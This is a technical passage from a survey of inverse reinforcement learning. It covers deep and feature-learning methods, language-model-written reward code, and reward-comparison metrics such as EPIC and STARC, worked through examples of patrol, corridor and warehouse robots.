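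Gaussian-process IRL was tested on a simulated highway where the driver must not exceed a certain speed near police cars. The task depends on context because a speed that is acceptable elsewhere can be bad near a police car. Gaussian-process IRL was among the three best methods, as was the earlier method of logical combinations. One fixed reward is enough here because the state includes the positions of the police cars. Modeling a driver who slows down for ten minutes after passing one would require a state that also records how long ago the driver passed it.

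#### Deep networks

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the weighted sum with a neural network g(φ(s), θ), where θ stands for the network's parameters. Maximum entropy makes this easy, because the gradient splits into two factors:

Σₛ [ expert's visits to s − model's expected visits to s ] · ∂g(φ(s), θ)/∂θ

The first factor shows which states need a higher or lower reward, and backpropagation uses this error to work out how to adjust the network's parameters. With a single linear layer, the approach reduces to Ziebart and colleagues' original method.

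The researchers compared the network with earlier methods on two artificial grids, using demonstrations in which 30 per cent of actions were random. In Objectworld, a cell is good if it lies within three cells of one colour and within two of another, bad if it is near only the first colour, and neutral otherwise. The linear model could not represent this rule well. The Gaussian process learned it from few demonstrations, and the network matched the Gaussian process when given more.

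In Binaryworld, every cell is red or blue, and the reward depends on how many of the nine cells in a 3 by 3 block are blue. Four is good, five is bad, and any other number is neutral. Logical combinations would need a separate rule for each of the 2⁹ = 512 possible blocks. The Gaussian process also did poorly, because blocks that look almost alike can have opposite rewards. The network recovered the reward accurately from 128 demonstrations.

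Wulfmeier and colleagues also trained the network on raw maps, without hand-made features, by adding filters that combine information from neighbouring cells. This version needed more demonstrations but approached the same performance. The filters do not combine information across time, so a network given only the current cells would still fail on the guard's patrol, because the proof covers every reward on those states, linear or not.

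### Features that people teach

A deep network has to learn from the same demonstrations both which aspects of the world matter and how much they matter. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu and Tomlin (2020) proposed asking people to teach a missing feature directly. Their method, FERL, uses "feature traces". To teach "close to the laptop", for example, a person places the robot arm above the laptop and guides it away until the distance feels comfortable.

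The person only has to make sure that the feature keeps falling along the way. For every pair of states in a trace, a network φ learns to rank the earlier one higher, using the probability

P(s ranks above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / [ exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)) ]

A trace of 31 states, the average length in Bobu and colleagues' experiments, gives 465 such comparisons. A second part of the training objective encourages all traces to start at the same high value and end at the same low one.

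The robot also needs to detect when a feature is missing. When a person pushes the arm, FERL calculates the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. If the person pushed much harder than that, the known features do not explain the push well, and the robot asks for traces.

Four traces were enough to teach simple features, such as height above the table. Bobu and colleagues then compared FERL with a deep maximum-entropy method on three tasks, each with one feature missing. FERL's reward was closer to the true one at every amount of data. It was still closer when the traces came from 12 non-experts, who had technical backgrounds and used a simulator. But FERL had no reliable advantage when the robot had to learn all its features from non-experts. The deep method had an advantage in the comparison because it was given expert demonstrations on a real arm.

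FERL's features are functions of the current state, so a person can't use them to teach a phase that the state doesn't record. FERL's test for missing features may also fail to detect this problem. Suppose the carrier's trolley is a robot that returns in the fast lane, and someone pushes it into the smooth one. The feature "in the smooth lane" fully explains this push, so the robot adjusts its weights and doesn't ask for a new feature. On its next outward trip it takes the smooth lane, and someone pushes it back. Each push can be explained on its own, so the missing feature is apparent only from the contradiction between them.

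Ngui and colleagues tested a preference of this kind, in which the arm should avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. FERL's inputs don't include whether the cup is open, so it learned the same feature for open and closed cups. Ngui and colleagues' own models receive that information, and the two most flexible had almost no error with a closed cup. What a robot carries often indicates the phase of a fetching task, so recording it can be a simple substitute for memory.

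*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) looks for features whose role in the reward is still unclear from the demonstrations. A feature that the demonstrator cares about should vary little between demonstrations, so one that varies widely may need more data. The robot names such features in plain language and asks for demonstrations that address them, which recovered the reward significantly better than asking at random. If the robot measured variation by totals over a whole trip, it would not flag the carrier's lane features, because every trip covers ten cells of each lane, even though the carrier has no well-defined preference between them. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) builds on this kind of detection and also assumes a linear reward over a given list of candidate features, though a language model can supply the list.

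### Features and reward code from language models

Without any demonstrations, a language model may encode the facts that glass breaks and that the colour of an aisle is irrelevant. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of knowledge to rule out accidental explanations of the demonstrations. Each demonstration comes with an instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop", which the language model uses to mark which of 19 numbers in the state matter. During training, the method randomly changes the other numbers one at a time and penalises the reward network if its output changes.

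The researchers tested this on a robot arm handing over a coffee mug. Masked IRL needed up to 4.7 times less data than an earlier method that used the instruction only as a network input. On a real robot, the gap between the trajectories it chose and the best available ones was 45 per cent smaller than with the earlier method. Simply deleting the numbers the language model marked as irrelevant worked poorly.

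In the warehouse, the instruction "go slowly with glass" could rule out the aisle as the reason for going slowly, without a demonstration in a new layout, if the state records the load. Masked IRL can't add the load to the state if it is missing. It lets the reward depend on the instruction, so a person could give a new instruction at every phase, but then the person has to switch the reward. The handover itself has only one stage.

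#### Rewards written as programs

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the whole reward as a Python function. The model first generates several functions from some expert and random runs. A search program then repeatedly gives the model states that a function scores badly, prompts it for a corrected version, and keeps the functions that best separate expert states from the rest. In some experiments, an agent trains on the best function, and the agent's runs become new negative examples.

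GRACE has been tried on tasks with several steps, in a set of simulated mazes called BabyAI. The comparison below gives the share of attempts that succeeded. GRACE had eight expert runs per task, and generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) had 2,000:

| Task | Agent trained on the true reward | GAIL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Open the matching door | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
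| Place an object between others | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| One reward for many tasks | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

The result with two doors is impressive, but it doesn't show that GRACE can discover phases. The state is a map of the whole maze, including the condition of objects, such as whether a door is locked, so progress is largely visible. Sapora and colleagues also used only the last state of each expert run as a positive example. That state shows the order of events only indirectly, for instance through the agent's position.

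A reward function that classifies states perfectly can still guide an agent poorly on the way to its goal. GRACE's functions separated expert states from negative ones perfectly on every BabyAI task, but on the matching-door task, agents trained with the resulting function succeeded less than half as often as agents trained with the true reward. On the two-door task, an early function left agents stuck. Sapora and colleagues fixed this by showing the language model complete expert runs and asking for a reward that rises steadily along them.

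GRACE's reward functions have the form reward(state), so they receive only the current state, although a program could easily record that the agent has already opened a door. *EvoNav* (2026) uses a language model to evolve rewards for robots moving through crowds, and its functions also score one frame at a time. *R²E* (2026) divides the search for reward code among three roles, called Explorer, Guardian and Evolver. Both *EvoNav* and *R²E* improve their code with feedback from the environment instead of inferring a reward from demonstrations. A simple change would be to pass the history to the function or let it update a small record at each step. The program would then be close to a reward machine, with the same risk of overfitting.

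### Testing the features before learning

It would help to know before training whether any weights on the chosen features can explain a demonstration. *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions* (Bečanović, Miller and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test of this for movements that minimise a weighted sum of candidate costs. Each choice of weights has its own best movement, and the test measures the distance from the recorded movement to the nearest of these. If the distance is large, the list of costs needs to change.

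For example, suppose a movement consists of two numbers, a robot's position in the first half of a task and its position in the second. The shelf is at 0 and the door is at 2. The candidate costs are the squared distance from the shelf and the squared distance from the door, each added up over both halves. For any weights, the best movement is to stay at one point between 0 and 2 for the whole task. A demonstrator who stands at the shelf and then at the door produces the movement (0, 2). The nearest movement that is best for some weights is (1, 1), at a distance of √2, or about 1.41, so the test rejects these costs.

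Giving each half its own costs reduces the distance to zero, but it does the same for every other pair of positions between the shelf and the door. We can now infer little about the demonstrator from a pass, because the test can reject a feature list that is too poor but not one that is too rich.

The exact distance is usually too hard to calculate, so Bečanović and colleagues calculate limits on it. A local search over the weights gives an upper limit, and a relaxed version of the problem gives a lower one. The designer can reject the list if the lower limit exceeds the acceptable error. In an example with five costs and 100 noisy observations, the true distance and the upper limit both averaged 4.09, and the lower limit averaged 3.78.

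A faster method, of the kind Lin and colleagues used to segment squats, produced movements 6.98 away on average. Such a method always returns some weights, but these can be much worse than the best available if the list of costs is poor. The distance test is also limited, because Bečanović and colleagues developed it for convex costs and tried it only on small artificial examples.

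## Testing a learned reward

Good features don't guarantee good weights, so the learned reward needs its own tests. The usual tests compare the learner's behaviour with the expert's, but in the patrol task, a robot that never patrols can get a perfect score on some of them.

### Comparing behaviour

The simplest test measures the distance between the learner's and the expert's feature expectations. This distance is zero for the mixture of robots that each park in one cell. The test can also miss failure in a whole phase. With γ = 0.9, everything after step 50 carries only 0.5 per cent of the total weight, so a learner can fail completely from then on with little effect on the distance.

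Arora and Doshi recommend measuring lost value instead. Their "inverse learning error" is the difference between the values of the expert's policy and the learned one, both under the true reward. Computing it requires knowing the true reward, so its use is mostly limited to simulations. A mistake in that reward can also make the measured error wrong. For example, if the tester assumes that the patrol's true reward depends only on the cell, the parking robots have an inverse learning error of zero.

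Another measure is the share of recorded steps at which the learned policy picks the expert's action. Arora and Doshi warn that policies that differ in only one state can produce very different results. In the patrol, that state is the middle cell, M. A robot that always turns left there matches 75 per cent of the expert's actions, the most that any stationary policy on cells can achieve, yet it never guards B.

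Held-out likelihood is the probability that the model gives to recordings it was not trained on, usually reported as the average log probability per step. The parking robots fail this test because they would never make the recorded moves. But a robot that turns at random at M scores −0.35, which looks good compared with the −1.10 of a uniform guess among three actions. The model must also predict each action without receiving it as input, so PRISM's score is not a valid forecast if its network was given the action.

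The table shows these measures for both impostors, along with three measures of movement or memory. The entries hold if each parking robot heads for its own cell from wherever it starts.

| Measure | Patrol | Park in a random cell | Random turn at M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in feature expectations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value lost, any reward on cells | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement with recorded actions | 100% | 50% | 75% |
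| Log-likelihood per step | 0 | −∞ | −0.35 |
| Discounted number of moves | 10 | 1.05 | 10 |
| Long-run share of station visits in the right order | 100% | None | 49% |
| Value lost, reward with memory | 0 | 4.02 | 2.10 |

The tester can detect the parking robots by counting moves, but not the random turner, because its discounted count of each kind of move is the same as the patrol's. To detect the random turner, the tester has to look at pairs of consecutive moves, which show how often the robot returns straight to the station it just left.

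Likelihood measures how well a model predicts each step from a situation the expert reached, so it doesn't show where the learner's own choices lead. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) therefore scores likelihood and free-running behaviour separately. In its pedestrian task, with 52 participants, it held back 8 of 40 shared maps and ran each model for 200 episodes per participant. People succeeded in 52 per cent of the held-out episodes. The reward-learning models' success rates were 8 to 27 percentage points higher, which is an error in a model of people, though it would be welcome in a robot.

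### When two rewards are the same

One might hope to skip behaviour and compare the learned weights with the true ones. But very different numbers can express the same preferences. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes no decision, and neither does potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the potential Φ is any function of the state. The added terms cancel along an infinite path except for −Φ(s₀), as in adversarial IRL. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case.

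In the corridor with a reward of 1 at the door, let Φ be 0 at the shelf, 5 in the middle and 10 at the door:

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the shelf | 0 | 0 |
| Shelf to middle | 0 | 4.5 |
| Middle to shelf | 0 | −5 |
| Stay in the middle | 0 | −0.5 |
| Middle to door | 0 | 4 |
| Door to middle | 1 | −4.5 |
| Stay at the door | 1 | 0 |

The first function rewards the robot for being at the door, while the second rewards it only for approaching the door. Yet when the robot starts at the shelf, each policy has the same value under both. For example, going to the door and staying there has a value of 8.1 under either function.

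When actions have uncertain results, a designer can make a third harmless change by raising the reward for one outcome of an action and lowering it for another, as long as the action's average reward stays the same. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses the result that two rewards rank all policies identically in a given environment exactly when some combination of these three changes turns one into the other.

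If the potential depends on a clock, shaping can turn a fixed reward into one that varies over the cycle without changing any decision. A learned reward that varies over the cycle therefore doesn't prove that the agent's preferences change. The rewards in all phases must share one scale, because doubling the rewards in one phase alone changes how much the agent will give up in another phase to do well in that one. Methods that fit each window separately, and recover its weights only up to scale, lose the relative scale of the phases.

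Noise is another reason not to trust raw weights. Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024), in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, review fast methods of the kind Lin and colleagues used on squats. With these methods, even very small recording errors can produce a completely different set of weights, so applying them to short windows could show a switch of reward that never happened. The researchers also note that few studies put the recovered weights back into the model and check that it reproduces the movement. They propose searching for the weights and the best-fitting optimal movement together. In simulated reaching, this tolerated very large amounts of noise and ran 15 times faster than the usual approach, which solves the whole planning problem again for every candidate set of weights. In 2026, Mehrdad and colleagues still list sensitivity to noise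 and modelling errors as a weakness of the fast methods.

### EPIC

Several measures remove the harmless differences before comparing rewards. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the first, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It has three steps:

1. Choose a distribution over states, one over actions, and a "coverage distribution" over transitions, which determines how much each transition counts.
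2. Replace each reward R with a standard version that shaping doesn't affect:

   C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

   where S, S′ and A are independent random draws from the chosen distributions.
3. Compute the correlation ρ between the two standard versions over the coverage distribution, and return √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in scale and shaping, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones. Gleave and colleagues prove that if the distance is small, the best policy for one reward does nearly as well as possible under the other. This holds even in environments with different dynamics, as long as the coverage distribution includes the transitions that each reward's best policy makes there.

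Coverage matters in practice. The researchers built a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward in a maze except near one spot, where it is higher than at the goal. With coverage from an expert's runs, the EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.00005, because the expert never goes near the spot. The distance was 0.017 with random runs and 0.397 with a mixture of both. A learned reward that is right in the first phase of a task and wrong in the second could go undetected in the same way. For example, if the first phase ends only after ten correct choices in a row among four actions, random runs reach the second phase about once in a million attempts.

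Skalse and colleagues raise two further objections to EPIC. Its bound on the lost value depends on the size of the rewards, which can be huge even when the best and worst policies differ very little in value. EPIC can also assign a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically in every environment. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) adds that calculating EPIC exactly requires every transition, so it is feasible only in small environments.

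### STARC

The alternative that Skalse and colleagues propose, Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), is a family of distances that use the environment's dynamics. One version works as follows:

1. Pick any policy, keep it fixed, and compute its value V in each state under R. Replace R with

   c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[ R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) ]

   where S′ is the random next state after action a.
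2. Divide the result by its length, unless it is zero everywhere.
3. Return the distance between the two results.

If the fixed policy in the corridor is to stay put, the original and shaped rewards in the table both become 9 for moving from the middle to the door, −9 for moving back and 0 for everything else. The distance between them is therefore zero.

The two candidate rewards from the start, which give the three cells values of (0, ½, 1) and (½, 0, 1), are a harder case because both make going to the door optimal. Their STARC distance is 1.17, on a scale from 0 for the same preferences to 2 for opposite ones, so the metric detects a disagreement that would appear only if someone locked the door.

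The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically. It also limits the possible loss. If R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

V₁(π₁) − V₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max V₁ − min V₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

where V₁ is value under R₁, the maximum and minimum are over all policies, and U is a constant for the environment. A matching lower bound guarantees that when the distance is large, some pair of policies really does produce a large loss.

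Over 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, this version had a correlation of 0.856 with the value actually lost. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD, an earlier distance that also uses the dynamics. In a simulated robot arm with continuous states, sampling made the distances much less reliable. Two equivalent rewards, whose true distance is zero, came out 0.90 apart. The ranking was still right, with the opposite reward furthest away at 1.71.

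All these distances require a second reward to compare with the learned one. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends them for data that include the true rewards, where they can be computed without training a policy. Without a true reward, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods, since agreement between methods makes a result more credible. That agreement is weak support if all the methods leave out the same memory.

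### Comparing rewards that have memory

EPIC and STARC compare rewards that are functions of a state, an action and a next state. To put a reward with memory in this form, the tester adds the reward machine's node or the clock reading to each state. If the two rewards use different machines, the tester runs both side by side and adds a node from each to the world's state. The tester should drop combinations that can never occur, but the names of the nodes don't matter.

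In the patrol, this means comparing rewards on the six states that include the last station visited. A constant reward becomes zero in step 1 of STARC and stays zero, so its distance from the reward for reaching the station that is due is 1. The tester could not have written the reward for reaching the due station on the three original cells, which do not record the last station visited.

The coverage distribution for EPIC has to include every phase. It can come from random runs that start partway through the task, or from the mixture of expert and random runs that exposed the flaw in Mirage.

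### Retraining and transfer

A more direct test is to train a new agent on the learned reward and see what it does. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) does this in a maze and in a simulated kitchen with several subtasks. In the kitchen, the score is the average number of subtasks completed, regardless of order, so it would not reveal whether an agent did them in the wrong order.

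It is important to train the new agent from scratch. Gleave and colleagues learned rewards for a maze in four ways: by regression on the true rewards, from comparisons between runs, and with two versions of adversarial IRL (AIRL), which trains a policy alongside the reward. They then trained new agents in the same maze and in one with the wall moved. Scores closer to zero are better:

| Reward | EPIC distance from true reward | Policy trained alongside | New agent, same maze | New agent, wall moved |
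|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.04 | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Comparisons | 0.07 | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.57 | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.78 | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The EPIC distances, computed without training any agent, correctly showed a problem with the AIRL rewards that the policies trained alongside those rewards did not reveal. The rewards probably made sense only along the paths those policies took.

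#### What one environment can reveal

A reward that fits the expert perfectly in one environment may not transfer to another. According to Skalse, the behavior of an expert who acts with a known kind of randomness is enough to rank all policies in that environment, while an exactly optimal expert's behavior usually identifies only the best ones. Neither guarantees transfer. If the dynamics differ for even one action in one state, then for every reward there is another that fits the expert equally well in the first environment but differs from it almost as much as possible in the second.

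The proof uses rewards that depend on the outcome of an action. In a variant of Skalse's example, a robot on a slippery floor tries to move right and ends up to the right, the upper right or the lower right with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for each of these outcomes. Another gives −1 for straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. Both rewards reverse these signs for moves to the left, so the robot behaves identically under either. On a dry floor, where it always moves straight, the robot goes right under the first reward and left under the second. Skalse proves a similar result for a change in the discount factor.

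*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact test of whether observing one expert in each of two environments is enough to determine a reward that depends only on the state and action. The test assumes that the experts' behaviour is random in a known way. One expert's behaviour determines the reward once the value of every state is known, so two experts leave two unknown values per state. Because the experts share a reward, these values must satisfy one equation for each state and action. The reward is determined, up to a constant, exactly when the equations leave a single degree of freedom.

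Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts can identify the reward if the state includes something, such as a clock, that evolves on its own whatever the agent does. This is because a bonus that everyone receives at noon, for example, doesn't change anyone's behaviour. The ambiguity is harmless while the agent can't affect the clock or the length of the task. But if a robot can finish early, a spurious bonus for the evening gives it a reason to work slowly.

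*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) offers a more practical standard. It defines a learned reward as ε-transferable to a set of environments if, in each one, the best behaviour under the learned reward earns within ε of the maximum true reward. The tester therefore has to specify which environments the reward should transfer to, and for a phased task these should include some with changed phases.

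### Deciding between one reward and several

Suppose a designer has recordings of a task and wants to know whether one reward is enough. A reasonable procedure has four steps.

The designer should fit three models with the same algorithm and features: one reward on the current state, one reward on the state plus a clock or memory, and several rewards that switch. Without the second model, the designer can't distinguish a changing reward from a missing piece of state. The designer should also set aside whole recordings for testing, because neighbouring steps from one recording are too alike to split between training and testing.

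**Comparison with a penalty for extra parameters.** Testing on held-out data already penalises overfitting, but a designer who tries many models can still pick one that did well by luck. A common safeguard is the Bayesian information criterion, which requires each extra parameter to raise the log-likelihood of the fitted data by at least ½ ln n, where n is the number of observations. For the family car, the best two-driver model makes the 25 trips about 26 times as probable as the one-driver model does, a log-likelihood gain of 3.25. The required gain for its two extra parameters is ln 25 = 3.22, so the result is practically a tie. If the observations are the five weeks instead of the trips, the required gain is only 1.61 and the two-driver model wins clearly. When the answer depends on such a choice, the designer needs more recordings. Five more weeks with the same pattern would double the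 gain to 6.5, while the required gain would rise to at most 3.9. In practice, a penalty can be very weak. In their 2026 study of reaching, Mehrdad and colleagues multiplied the penalty on changes in the weights by 10⁻⁹, which can hardly have restrained 175 of them.

**Error patterns.** Sorting the steps that the single reward predicts badly by time, place, person and previous event can show what the model lacks. The courier's errors all occur at the depot, and the previous trip explains every one. If the courier chose at random, 20 trips would alternate perfectly about once in 524,000 attempts. If errors depend on the previous event, the model needs memory, and if they depend on the time, it needs a clock. If they depend on the person or the day, the cause could be separate rewards or a missing feature. Errors with no pattern suggest ordinary mistakes, which a better noise model can handle.

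**Change the phases.** Models that fit the original task equally well can disagree when its phases change. The carrier who goes out empty in the fast lane and returns with glass in the smooth one might be responding to the time, the direction or the load. Suppose that the load is what matters:

| Learned reward depends on | Original trip | Corridor of 15 cells | Glass on the way out |
|---|---|---|---|
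| A clock that switches at step 10 | Correct | Changes lane 5 cells early | Rushes the glass |
| The direction of travel | Correct | Correct | Rushes the glass |
| The load | Correct | Correct | Correct |

Lengthening the first phase can rule out the clock as the cause of the switch in lane preference, and swapping the phases can rule out the direction. The designer needs only one new demonstration of each change. If the reward based on the load predicts both demonstrations, one reward is enough, even though the lane preference switches halfway through the original trip.

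When new demonstrations are impossible, the designer can still check how much the existing ones leave undetermined. Kim and colleagues measure the most that the truly optimal policy could lose under any reward in their feasible set. The designer can also plan the changed task under several rewards from that set. If the plans differ, the demonstrations don't determine what the robot should do in the changed task.
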